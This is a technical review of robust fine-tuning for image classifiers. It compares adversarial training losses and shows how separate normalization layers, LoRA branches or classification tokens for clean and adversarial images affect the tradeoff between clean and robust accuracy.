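# Separate lightweight branches for clean and adversarial objectives in robust fine-tuning

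## Training one network on clean and perturbed images

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Ordinary training makes the network accurate on pictures like those it trained on, but leaves it vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network mislabel them. Adversarial training, the most dependable defence so far, trains the network on altered pictures, alone or together with the originals. This network resists attack much better but usually makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

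One family of methods tries to reduce that loss of accuracy by sharing most of the network's weights between clean and altered images and adding a small set of parameters used for only one of the two. These may be a second set of normalization layers, an extra input token or a low-rank side branch. Researchers disagree about why this helps, and some argue that the extra parameters are unnecessary.

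### Attacks and budgets

An attacker with complete freedom could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so any test of robustness has to limit the change. The usual limit, called the perturbation budget (epsilon, or ε), caps the change to each colour value of each pixel. On a scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most eight. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack, and the figure means little unless the attack and budget are stated.

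Finding a harmful alteration is an optimization problem. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. An attack holds the weights still and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and moves each one by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and repeats them:

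x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + η · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(x(t); θ), y) ) ]

Here f is the network, θ its weights, y the correct label and η the step size. Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. PGD-10 takes ten such steps.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established PGD's reputation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network trained to withstand PGD should also withstand other attacks of this kind.

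That was too optimistic as a guide to testing. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed PGD's failures partly on its fixed step size and partly on the cross-entropy loss it usually maximizes. When a network is extremely confident in the right label, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic. PGD then has no direction to follow, even if the network is easy to fool.

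Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically. One maximizes the cross-entropy, and the other maximizes a loss that does not change when the network's outputs are rescaled. FAB searches for a very small change to the image that changes the predicted label. Square Attack uses no gradients and instead queries the network up to 5,000 times. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

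### Losses that mix the two kinds of image

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

S is the set of perturbations within the budget, and E is the average over the training data. In practice, the training program takes a batch of images, runs a few steps of PGD against the current network, and then updates the weights as usual on the perturbed batch. Each attack step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, which makes adversarial training slow.

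Clean images appear in this objective only as starting points for the attack. The hybrid loss gives them a term of their own:

α · L(f(x; θ), y) + (1 − α) · max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary training, and α = 0 gives the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. For values in between, the same weights receive separate gradients from the clean and adversarial objectives.

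Hybrid training with every parameter shared can produce a network that resists PGD but not stronger attacks. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset with α = 0.5 and a budget of 16/255. It scored 93.70% on clean images and 29.86% under PGD-10, but only 0.48% under AutoAttack, so most of its apparent robustness was resistance to one weak attack.

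The other common loss comes from TRADES, a method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. In the form most later work uses, it reads:

CE(f(x; θ), y) + β · KL(f(x̃; θ), f(x; θ))

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image and x̃ is the perturbed image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they are the same. The hybrid loss pushes the prediction on the perturbed image towards the correct label. TRADES pushes it towards the network's own prediction on the clean image and uses the correct label only in the first term.

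TRADES treats robust error as the sum of natural error and boundary error. Natural error occurs when the classifier mislabels the clean image, and boundary error occurs when it labels the clean image correctly but the image lies within ε of a decision boundary. The cross-entropy term targets natural error, while the KL term moves the boundary away from the data. Raising β gives the KL term more weight. In the TRADES experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, increasing β from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy under a 20-step attack from 26.53% to 50.64% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%.

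Papers that use a "TRADES-style" loss generate x̃ in different ways. The original method uses gradient ascent on the KL term, as does *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). The KL term and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so this attack has to start from a tiny random perturbation. *AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2024), which presents a method for adapting pretrained networks, instead uses gradient ascent on the cross-entropy.

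The KL term contains both the clean and the perturbed predictions, so its gradient flows back through both unless a stop-gradient treats one of them as a constant. The measured angle between "the clean gradient" and "the adversarial gradient" therefore depends on which loss produced them.

### The tradeoff

*Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) shows how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy on a large dataset, ImageNet. The model was ViT-B16, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters that processes an image as a sequence of patches. After ordinary training, it scored 82.64% on clean images and 0% under PGD-40 at a budget of 4/255. After adversarial training, it scored 76.88% and 56.19%. A stronger test, which combined AutoAttack with another attack, lowered the robust accuracy only to 54.15%, so the robustness was not illusory like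 the hybrid ResNet's.

Some of the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy can come from the task itself. The TRADES paper gives an example in which the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into cells of width ε, with labels that alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that learns the cells exactly has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can always push a point into the next cell. A classifier that labels every point positive has 50% error with or without an attack. No single classifier can have both 0% clean error and 50% robust error here, whether its parameters are shared or separate. The example doesn't show how much of the loss on real images is unavoidable. A better arrangement of parameters might recover any loss that comes from how the network is trained.

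Clean and robust accuracy can also conflict in ordinary fine-tuning, without any training for robustness. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked 231 models fine-tuned with seven methods. On Caltech-256, a dataset of varied objects, accuracy under a weak attack (1/255) rose to about 25% by step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy reached roughly 90% within 1,000 steps. They attribute this to the network first benefiting from general features it already has, then learning predictive but fragile ones from the new dataset.

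### Normalization layers and low-rank branches

Batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced in *Batch Normalization*, rescales the signals inside a network so that training runs faster. For one channel of one layer, with x the incoming value, it computes:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + c)

z = γ · x̂ + b

During training, the layer computes the normalization statistics, the mean μ and variance σ², from the images in the current batch, so the result for one image depends on the others in its batch. At inference, the layer uses fixed averages from training instead. Gradient descent learns the affine parameters, the scale γ and offset b, like any other weights. The small constant c prevents division by zero. Each channel has its own statistics and affine parameters, so a layer with 64 channels has 128 of each.

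When a batch mixes clean and perturbed images, batch normalization computes its statistics over the mixture. Dual batch normalization is meant to avoid this by keeping one full set of normalization layers for clean images and another for adversarial ones. This duplicates both the statistics and the affine parameters, and it is not obvious which duplicate matters. At inference, each layer reduces to a single straight-line function of x, whose slope, γ/√(σ² + c), and intercept both combine the statistics with the affine parameters. An experimenter therefore has to separate the two during training to learn what each contributes. Vision transformers mostly use layer normalization, which works within one image and has affine parameters but no batch statistics.

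A LoRA branch adds capacity at a different place, alongside a weight matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for adapting large language models cheaply. Take a pretrained matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B of size d × r and A of size r × k, where the rank r is small. The layer's output becomes:

h = Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x

B starts at zero, so the branch initially changes nothing. Training W directly adjusts d × k parameters, while training the branch adjusts r × (d + k). For a square layer of width 768 and a rank of 8, the branch has 12,288 parameters, about 2% of the 589,824 in W.

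After training, an engineer can add BA into W, and the layer then runs as fast as before. Subtracting BA and adding another product B′A′ switches the network to a different task. Hu and colleagues note that once a branch is merged into the weights, it is hard to process inputs for different branches in the same batch. Keeping the branches unmerged avoids this problem but makes the network somewhat slower.

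### Where fine-tuning starts

Most people build a large classifier by taking a pretrained feature extractor, adding a new final layer for their labels, and continuing training on their own images. Robust fine-tuning adds adversarial examples to this training. The min-max optimization is the same, except that the attack runs against the whole network while the update may change only some of the weights.

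When most weights stay frozen, it matters a lot whether the starting network had ordinary or adversarial pretraining. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compared six fine-tuning methods on two transformer architectures, using PGD-10 at 8/255. With ordinary pretraining, every method that updated only a small part of the network stayed below 20% robust accuracy on Caltech-256, and training the final layer alone gave less than 5%. With adversarial pretraining, LoRA averaged 50.72% across CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 on the vision transformer. A few trainable parameters seem able to transfer robustness from the frozen weights to a new task, but mostly unable to create it.

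Hua and colleagues concluded that robust pretraining is necessary, but later work makes that look too strong for networks in which every weight can change. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, point out that nearly all widely used public models had ordinary pretraining. They fine-tuned six of these in full. With a fixed perturbation budget of 4/255, a convolutional network pretrained on image–caption pairs with a method called CLIP reached only 2.80% clean and 1.60% robust accuracy on a dataset of car models, because the attack delayed its adaptation to the new task. When the budget started at zero and increased gradually, the same network reached 90.90% clean and 74.10% robust accuracy.

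The schedule did not help everywhere. On dog breeds, a vision transformer gained 14 points of clean accuracy but lost about four points of robust accuracy. Still, the car classifier collapsed largely because of how the training was run. The choice of loss also matters. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP models more robust when it keeps CLIP's original pretraining loss.

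Theory offers some support for starting from an adversarially pretrained model, though in a much simpler setting. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that an adversarially pretrained linear transformer can approach the best possible robust error on new tasks after seeing only clean examples, and that an ordinarily pretrained one cannot, even with unlimited data. These models adapt through examples in their input, without weight updates, so the theorem applies to fine-tuning only by analogy.

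Training time is a reason to use faster attacks. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) tested a two-stage recipe that first trains the final layer adversarially, then the whole network. Using PGD in both stages took 4.2 times as long as using FGSM and added 0.08 points of robust accuracy at the smaller perturbation budget and 1.22 at the larger.

### What to share and what to keep

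Anyone who splits a network has to decide which parameters are shared, which are separate, and which remain at inference. Rebuffi and colleagues write the shared parameters as ψ and the separate ones as φ_clean and φ_adv, which turns the hybrid loss into:

α · L(f(x; ψ, φ_clean), y) + (1 − α) · max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; ψ, φ_adv), y)

Both terms send gradients to ψ, while each φ receives gradients from only one. A weight can also be called "shared" if it processes both kinds of image but, because of a stop-gradient, learns from only one. If both sets of φ are kept after training, the network has a clean mode and a robust mode, and one must be chosen for each image. AutoLoRa instead trains a LoRA branch on the clean objective and discards it before inference, which leaves one network with a single mode.

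## The view that clean and adversarial images need separate statistics

The two-domain hypothesis is the original explanation for dual batch normalization (BN). According to this hypothesis, clean and adversarial images come from different distributions and therefore produce different signals inside a network, so a BN layer with one set of statistics for both fits neither.

An invented example makes the problem concrete. Suppose that in one channel the clean images have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, while the adversarial images have a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. For a batch with equal numbers of each, the layer computes:

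μ = (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5

σ² = (1 + 2)/2 + (0 − 1)²/4 = 1.75

The last term is there because the gap between the two means adds to the overall variance. After normalization, the clean signals have a mean of −0.38 and a variance of 0.57, and the adversarial signals have a mean of 0.38 and a variance of 1.14. Separate layers would give each kind a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

This mismatch is not necessarily harmful, because later layers could learn to work with off-centre signals. The hypothesis therefore also requires that the shared weights cannot learn one representation that suits both kinds of image.

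### Adding clean images to adversarial training

The main evidence is an ImageNet experiment by Xie and Yuille (2019). In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, they trained a ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network, with a large perturbation budget of 16/255. Their targeted attack steered each image towards a randomly chosen wrong label. This is harder than causing any mistake at all, so their robust accuracies look high compared with results from untargeted attacks. The attack took 30 steps during training and up to 2,000 in testing.

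| Training images | Normalization | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10 (%) | PGD-2000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | One BN | 62.3 | 52.5 | 39.2 |
| Clean and adversarial | One BN | 78.0 | 56.2 | 20.9 |
| Clean and adversarial | Two BNs, adversarial one in use | 64.4 | 51.8 | 38.3 |
| Clean and adversarial | Group normalization | 67.5 | 52.1 | 39.0 |

Adding clean images to the training of an ordinary one-BN network lowered its robust accuracy under PGD-2000 by 18.3 points. Under PGD-10, this hybrid network even appeared more robust than the one trained only on adversarial images. But as the attack ran longer, the hybrid network's accuracy kept falling, while the other network's levelled off at about 39%. Robust accuracy did not fall steadily as the share of clean images increased. Keeping 20% of them gave 32.1% under PGD-2000, and keeping 60% gave 15.3%, which is worse than keeping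 them all.

The remedy was dual batch normalization, which Xie and Yuille call mixture BN. Both kinds of image still pass through the same convolutional filters. In robust mode, the network scored within a point of the one trained only on adversarial images. In clean mode, it scored 79.3% on clean images, slightly above the 78.9% of an ordinarily trained network, but neither mode gives both results.

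As a repair this works very well. It is weaker as evidence for the hypothesis, because it duplicates the affine parameters too.

The group normalization result also fits the hypothesis poorly. Group normalization computes its mean and variance within a single image, over groups of channels, so one image never affects how the layer normalizes another. With it, hybrid training beat the two-BN network's robust mode in accuracy on both clean images and PGD-2000 attacks. This is consistent with the idea that batch statistics cause the trouble. But one set of weights and affine parameters handled both kinds of image, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network cannot learn a shared representation.

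Xie and Yuille also list exceptions. Hybrid training with ordinary BN stayed robust when they lowered the perturbation budget to 8/255, and other researchers had found the same on small datasets, including CIFAR-10. They suggest that smaller perturbations and simpler images narrow the gap between the two domains. Zhang and colleagues' hybrid ResNet-18 failed under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with the larger budget of 16/255, so the budget may matter more than the dataset.

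The length of the training attack also mattered a great deal. When Xie and Yuille trained with five attack steps instead of 30, the one-BN hybrid network's accuracy under PGD-2000 fell from 20.9% to 0.0%. The network trained only on adversarial images lost 3.3 points, and the two-BN network lost 7.1. The hybrid network still scored 41.5% under PGD-10, so it had apparently learned to resist mainly short attacks. It is not obvious how poorly fitting statistics would cause this.

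Another of their experiments shows a limit to what normalization can explain. They took the network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its BN layers on clean ones. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, nearly two-thirds of the way to the ordinary network's 78.9%. When they instead retrained the BN layers of an ordinarily trained network on adversarial images, it scored 0% under PGD-2000. Filters learned from adversarial images therefore work fairly well on clean ones, but retraining the BN layers did not make ordinary filters robust.

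### Do the statistics really differ?

Xie and Yuille plotted the running means and variances of 20 randomly chosen channels from their two sets of BNs. The two sets differed clearly, with larger means and variances for adversarial images. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) plots a similar gap between the fifteenth layers of two ResNet-26 models, one trained on clean images and the other on adversarial ones, and gives it as a reason to remove batch normalization altogether.

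Neither plot isolates the effect of the images. The two ResNet-26 models have different weights throughout, so their statistics would probably differ even on identical images. Xie and Yuille's network shares its filters, but clean and adversarial signals pass through different affine parameters before they reach the plotted layer. Zhang and colleagues later found that the statistics of clean and adversarial images are close when both pass through the same affine parameters.

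*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) argues that clean and adversarial examples must follow different distributions, since a classifier would label adversarial examples correctly if they followed the distribution it had learned. Its statistical tests detected the difference with as few as 50 misclassified examples per class. But with enough examples, such tests can detect even a very slight difference, so a positive result does not mean that the difference is large enough to disrupt a normalization layer.

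*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) tests this view more directly by replacing the stored training averages, which came from clean images, with statistics computed from the attacked batch. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this raised accuracy under an iterative attack similar to PGD from 7% to 69%. The same replacement lowered accuracy on clean images, so the improvement was not just a general benefit of fresh statistics. The results suggest that stored clean statistics fit attacked images badly, but part of the increase may come from the new statistics changing the function under attack.

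If clean and adversarial images count as two domains, it is unclear how many more domains there should be. *Towards Defending Multiple ℓp-norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (2020) proposes that each type of perturbation is a separate domain. In a convolutional network with four BN branches, each type produced distinct running means and variances.

*UNIFY* (Tareen and Yuan, 2026) gave one ResNet-34 a separate set of BN layers and a separate final layer for each of five datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to photographs. Its average accuracy was higher than that of five separately trained networks, and it needed about a fifth of the memory. However, digits and photographs differ much more than a photograph and a slightly altered copy do.

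*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) gives better support for the hypothesis. They started with a loss that trains the network to classify clean and adversarial images and penalizes it for representing an image and its perturbed copy differently. They added a second set of BNs for the clean images during training and discarded it afterwards, so the finished network had only the adversarial BNs and didn't need to switch between sets.

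With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this change alone raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.93% to 84.35% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.50% to 47.96%. A wider network gained 0.88 points of clean accuracy and 6.14 points of robust accuracy. Both networks also improved on both measures on CIFAR-100. Xie and Yuille thought a network could do without separate BNs when the images are small and the budget is moderate, as they are here. Either the gap between the domains still matters in these conditions, or the extra BNs help for some other reason.

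### AdvProp

Xie and Yuille took their pair of BNs from AdvProp, which Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) designed in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* for the opposite purpose, to improve accuracy on ordinary images. AdvProp uses adversarial images as additional training data to keep the network from overfitting, and the final network runs in clean mode.

Each training step makes a perturbed copy of a batch of clean images by attacking the network through the auxiliary BNs, which handle only adversarial images. It then passes the clean batch through the main BNs and the perturbed batch through the auxiliary ones, adds the two losses and updates all the weights. The auxiliary BNs are no longer needed after training. They add only 0.5% more parameters to EfficientNet-B7, the largest of the eight convolutional networks in the main experiments.

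The idea came from a simpler trial in which Xie and colleagues trained two of these networks first on adversarial images and then on clean ones. EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.8% on ImageNet, 0.3 points better than with ordinary training, but the smaller B3 did 0.2 points worse. The researchers suspected that the second stage partly overwrote useful features from the first, and that training on both kinds of images together, with separate normalization, would preserve them.

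AdvProp raised B7's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%. The gains were larger on more difficult test sets. On ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs that are hard for classifiers, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%. On a version of ImageNet with altered textures, where a network has to rely more on shape, it rose from 21.8% to 26.6%.

Comparing separate BNs with a single shared set is a useful test of the two-domain hypothesis, and the result is clearest in ResNets. Adding the same adversarial images to training lowered accuracy when they shared BNs with clean images and raised it when they had their own. ResNet-50 scored 76.7% after ordinary training, lost 3.2 points with shared BNs, and gained 0.4 points with separate ones. ResNet-152 lost 2.0 points with shared BNs and gained 0.8 with separate ones.

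The benefit of separation shrank as EfficientNets grew larger. AdvProp beat single-BN hybrid training by 0.9 points on B0, the smallest network, but by only 0.1 on B7. Xie and colleagues think larger networks are better at learning one representation for both kinds of image. To measure the remaining mismatch, they tested each trained network on clean images with the main BNs and then with the auxiliary ones. Accuracy differed by 3.4 points for B0 and 1.9 for B7.

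Separate BNs account for very little of B7's improvement on ordinary ImageNet images, because hybrid training with a single set had already brought the network to 85.1%. Separation did more on the difficult sets, such as ImageNet-A, where it raised accuracy from 40.4% to 44.7%. Network size alone cannot explain B7's result with a single set, because even a ResNet-200 lost 1.4 points when the two kinds of image shared BNs. Xie and colleagues suggest that the architecture matters as well.

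The best attack strength also depended on network size. B0 reached 77.6% with a budget of 1/255 but only 77.1% with 4/255, slightly below the 77.3% it reached without adversarial images. B7 did best with stronger attacks. At 6/255 it reached 85.3%, while its single-BN counterpart fell to 85.0%. Xie and colleagues' explanation is that stronger attacks push images further from the clean distribution, and small networks lack the capacity to learn from them. This agrees with Xie and Yuille's finding that one set of BNs is enough when the budget is small.

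In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) reproduced AdvProp's gains on a ResNet-50, raising accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%, but training took seven times as much computation as usual, mostly to generate the attacks. When they shortened AdvProp's training to match the usual amount of computation, accuracy fell to 66.8%. A one-step attack worked better on clean images than the default five steps, reaching 77.5% with three times the usual computation. Their own faster version reached 76.5% with no extra computation. They assumed that separate BNs were essential and kept them in every variant, so these experiments support AdvProp as a method but don't test the explanation for why it works.

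### TWINS

Robust fine-tuning adds a third possible source of statistics, the pretraining dataset. *TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a ResNet-50 adversarially pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tunes all of its weights on a smaller dataset. During training, the network runs in two ways with the same convolutional weights. The "Frozen Net" normalizes with the means and standard deviations stored from pretraining, and the "Adaptive Net" uses those of the current batch.

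The program attacks the Adaptive Net to perturb a batch of images, then sends half of the perturbed batch through each net:

Loss = Σ CE(f_adaptive(x̃), y) + λ · Σ CE(f_frozen(x̃), y)

The first sum covers one half of the batch and the second covers the other half, and λ weights the frozen pass. Every image in this loss is adversarial. A second version replaces each cross-entropy with a TRADES-style loss, whose KL term adds the clean images. Both terms of that loss are computed through both nets.

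TWINS separates old statistics from new ones, not clean images from adversarial ones. It has two sets of BN statistics, and Xu and colleagues describe it as using a dual BN framework, but Liu and colleagues themselves distinguish it from AdvProp on this point. They keep only the Adaptive Net at inference, so the finished classifier has a single mode.

Xu and colleagues also write the TWINS loss differently from the original. They put the adjustable weight on the adaptive pass instead of the frozen one, and they compute the cross-entropy on clean images, whereas Liu and colleagues' pseudocode uses perturbed images even in the TRADES version. This matters for any comparison of "clean" and "adversarial" gradients in TWINS, because the original version without the KL term has no clean objective.

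Liu and colleagues tested TWINS on five datasets with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Compared with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, it raised clean accuracy on all five, by an average of 2.18 points, and raised average accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.21 points. These figures use the more robust of two runs for each method. In the appendix's averages over three runs, the clean gain is about 2.7 points, but the robust gain is only about 0.5, and robust accuracy falls by roughly one point on Caltech-256 and 1.4 on a dataset of bird species. The evidence that TWINS improves clean accuracy is therefore much firmer than the evidence that it improves robustness.

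They offer two explanations for the gains. One is that the pretraining statistics carry information about robustness that fine-tuning would otherwise lose. To test this, they replaced the stored values in the Frozen Net with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every channel, which lowered both clean and robust accuracy. But on some datasets, including CIFAR-100 and a set of dog breeds, this version still beat ordinary adversarial training on at least one of the two measures, so the stored statistics could not be the only cause.

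Their other explanation concerns the size of the gradients. Standard batch normalization cancels the length of a weight vector w: doubling w doubles both the signal and its standard deviation, and the normalized output stays the same. As a result, the gradient gets larger as the weights get smaller:

‖∇w‖ = (1/‖w‖) · ‖∇u‖

Here u is w rescaled to length 1. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, can therefore enlarge the gradient without providing a steeper direction in which to reduce the loss. It also makes the gradient noisier. The Frozen Net divides by a fixed number, so its gradient doesn't depend on the size of the weights in this way.

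Measurements during training fit this account. With TWINS, the gradients were larger but in most epochs varied less relative to their size, and the weights moved away from their starting values faster. Robust accuracy also fell less late in training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-10 ended 0.83 points below its peak with TWINS, compared with 2.43 points for ordinary adversarial training. Increasing the weight decay did not reproduce the benefit. Across four weight decay settings on CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training never exceeded 48.46% under AutoAttack, while TWINS reached 51.65% at the highest setting, although its clean accuracy dropped to 87.33%.

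If this second explanation is right, an extra normalization path can improve training even when both paths process the same kind of image. An improvement from dual BN would not be enough to show that clean and adversarial images form two domains.

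## The view that a few separate trainable parameters are enough

Dual BN duplicates both the normalization statistics and the affine parameters. Under the two-domain hypothesis, it succeeds because of the separate statistics. A rival explanation is that the separate affine parameters are responsible, because a network trained on both objectives needs some weights that can differ between clean and adversarial images. On this view, the choice of which weights to separate matters much less.

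### Shared statistics, separate scales and offsets

Rebuffi and colleagues compared the two explanations on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50, the hybrid loss and a budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy fell to almost zero by the end of training with one shared set of BNs, but finished above 34% with dual BN. They then kept a single set of statistics but gave clean and adversarial images their own scales and offsets. This network matched dual BN, with high clean accuracy in clean mode and the same robust accuracy in robust mode.

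A mixed batch cannot distort the statistics of layer normalization or group normalization, so the two-domain hypothesis implies that a fully shared network using either should stay robust. In experiments, both networks lost nearly all their robustness, but they matched dual BN once they had separate scales and offsets.

The hypothesis doesn't easily explain either part of this result. The collapse happened in networks that had no batch statistics, and the repair worked in a network whose statistics were still shared.

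The argument has a small gap because, in the network with shared statistics, adversarial images were always normalized with the accumulated averages, not the statistics of the current batch. The network therefore probably never normalized a mixture of clean and adversarial images, which was Xie and Yuille's concern. Even so, it used one set of averages for both kinds of image, and if the hypothesis were right, those averages should have fitted at least one kind badly.

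The group normalization result contradicts Xie and Yuille, whose fully shared network with group normalization stayed robust. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their use of an untargeted attack, arguing that Xie and Yuille's weaker targeted attack had hidden the failure. That is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in budget, network depth and training attack, which took two steps in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiment and 30 in Xie and Yuille's. Short training attacks had ruined Xie and Yuille's one-BN hybrid network, so they may also have contributed to the collapse here.

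Zhang and colleagues later got a result between these two. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and tested them with AutoAttack, which includes untargeted attacks. Instance normalization, in the fourth row of the table, normalizes each channel of each image separately.

| Network and normalization | One set of affine parameters: clean (%) | One set: AutoAttack (%) | Two sets, robust mode: clean (%) | Two sets, robust mode: AutoAttack (%) |
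|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, batch (the two-set version also separates statistics) | 93.70 | 0.48 | 61.84 | 22.51 |
| ResNet-18, layer | 75.12 | 11.80 | 62.56 | 16.90 |
| ResNet-18, group | 81.85 | 14.50 | 70.27 | 18.30 |
| ResNet-18, instance | 92.55 | 1.20 | 52.29 | 16.10 |
| Vision transformer, layer | 92.21 | 1.84 | 58.02 | 12.44 |

(The original table appears to swap the labels of the transformer's two modes. The figures here follow the pattern of the other rows.)

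A second set of affine parameters raised robust accuracy in every case. Without it, the ResNets with layer and group normalization kept most of their robustness, while those with batch and instance normalization lost nearly all of it. Batch statistics can't explain this difference, because instance normalization doesn't use them, and neither does the transformer, whose robustness also collapsed. The type of normalization clearly affects how badly hybrid training fails, but neither explanation accounts for why.

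In robust mode with group normalization, the second set of parameters raised robust accuracy by 3.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 11.6 points. Someone who needed only one mode might reasonably prefer the shared network.

### One extra token

If the affine parameters work only because they can differ between clean and adversarial images, other small sets of parameters should also work. Rebuffi and colleagues tested several such sets on ViT-B16, which has no batch statistics. Hybrid training with every parameter shared still left this network with 82.37% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

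The smallest candidate was the classification token. A vision transformer converts each patch of an image into a vector, called a token, and its self-attention layers mix information between tokens. The classification token is an extra vector, learned in training and shared by all images. In this version of the architecture, the final layer averages the patch tokens and leaves out the classification token. The classification token can therefore change the predicted label only by influencing the patch tokens in earlier layers.

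Rebuffi and colleagues trained one network for each choice of separate parameters, with equal weight on the clean and adversarial losses:

| Separate parameters | Number added | Clean accuracy, clean mode (%) | Clean accuracy, robust mode (%) | PGD-40 accuracy, robust mode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that converts patches to vectors | 591,000 | 83.51 | 77.68 | 50.69 |
| Vectors that encode each patch's position | 151,000 | 83.65 | 77.75 | 49.99 |
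| All layer normalization scales and offsets | 38,000 | 83.63 | 77.65 | 50.02 |
| Classification token | 768 | 83.56 | 77.69 | 49.87 |

The four networks perform nearly identically. Duplicating the patch layer adds 770 times as many parameters as duplicating the token but raises robust accuracy by only 0.8 points. In clean mode, all four exceed the 82.64% clean accuracy of ordinary training, but none has any real robustness, with at most 0.02% accuracy under PGD-40. In robust mode, their robust accuracy is about six points below the 56.19% of purely adversarial training, while their clean accuracy is slightly above its 76.88%.

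The clean and robust modes use separate 768-number tokens but share 86 million weights, which do almost all the computation in both. The token is better understood as an input that selects between two behaviours those weights have learned than as the whole difference between a clean classifier and a robust one. A fully shared network has no such input, so it could behave differently on attacked images only by detecting the attack from the pixels. This reading fits the results, but Rebuffi and colleagues say they have no theory of why such a small change makes such a large difference.

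The two learned tokens were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.14. Interpolating between them gives intermediate behaviour.

Separate parameters helped only when the training attack was strong enough. With either of two one-step attacks, robust accuracy in robust mode was 0% and clean accuracy was about 81%, more than a point below ordinary training. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to defeat the one-step attack and the perturbed images stop being difficult. The adversarial branch would then no longer benefit the clean one. Two steps were enough to avoid this, and five steps added only 0.4 points of robust accuracy. Mei and colleagues had found a one-step attack better for clean accuracy, but on a ResNet-50 with separate batch normalization layers.

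Lowering α from 1 to 0.4, which shifts weight from the clean loss to the adversarial one, improved robust accuracy in robust mode to 52.19% and, unexpectedly, also improved clean accuracy in clean mode to 83.76%. The two traded off only when α fell below 0.4. Under a stronger combination of AutoAttack and another attack, robust mode at α = 0.4 had 49.55% accuracy, compared with 54.15% for purely adversarial training.

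The first-layer filters changed with the weighting. At α = 0.2 they resembled those of an adversarially trained network, and at α = 0.8 those of an ordinary one. At 0.4 and 0.6 they contained circle and star patterns that appear at neither extreme, so the shared weights seem to encode a distinct representation rather than a blend of the other two. Xie and Yuille had concluded that current networks fail to learn a unified representation of clean and adversarial images, but this network at least comes close to one.

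The gain in clean accuracy carried over to other data. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a smaller transformer from scratch on seven datasets, and hybrid training with two tokens beat ordinary training on all seven at the best of four budgets. Accuracy rose from 94.63% to 97.07% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.66% to 58.94% on DMLab, which contains scenes from a 3D game environment. At a budget of 8/255, however, accuracy on DMLab and on a dataset of house numbers fell below that of ordinary training.

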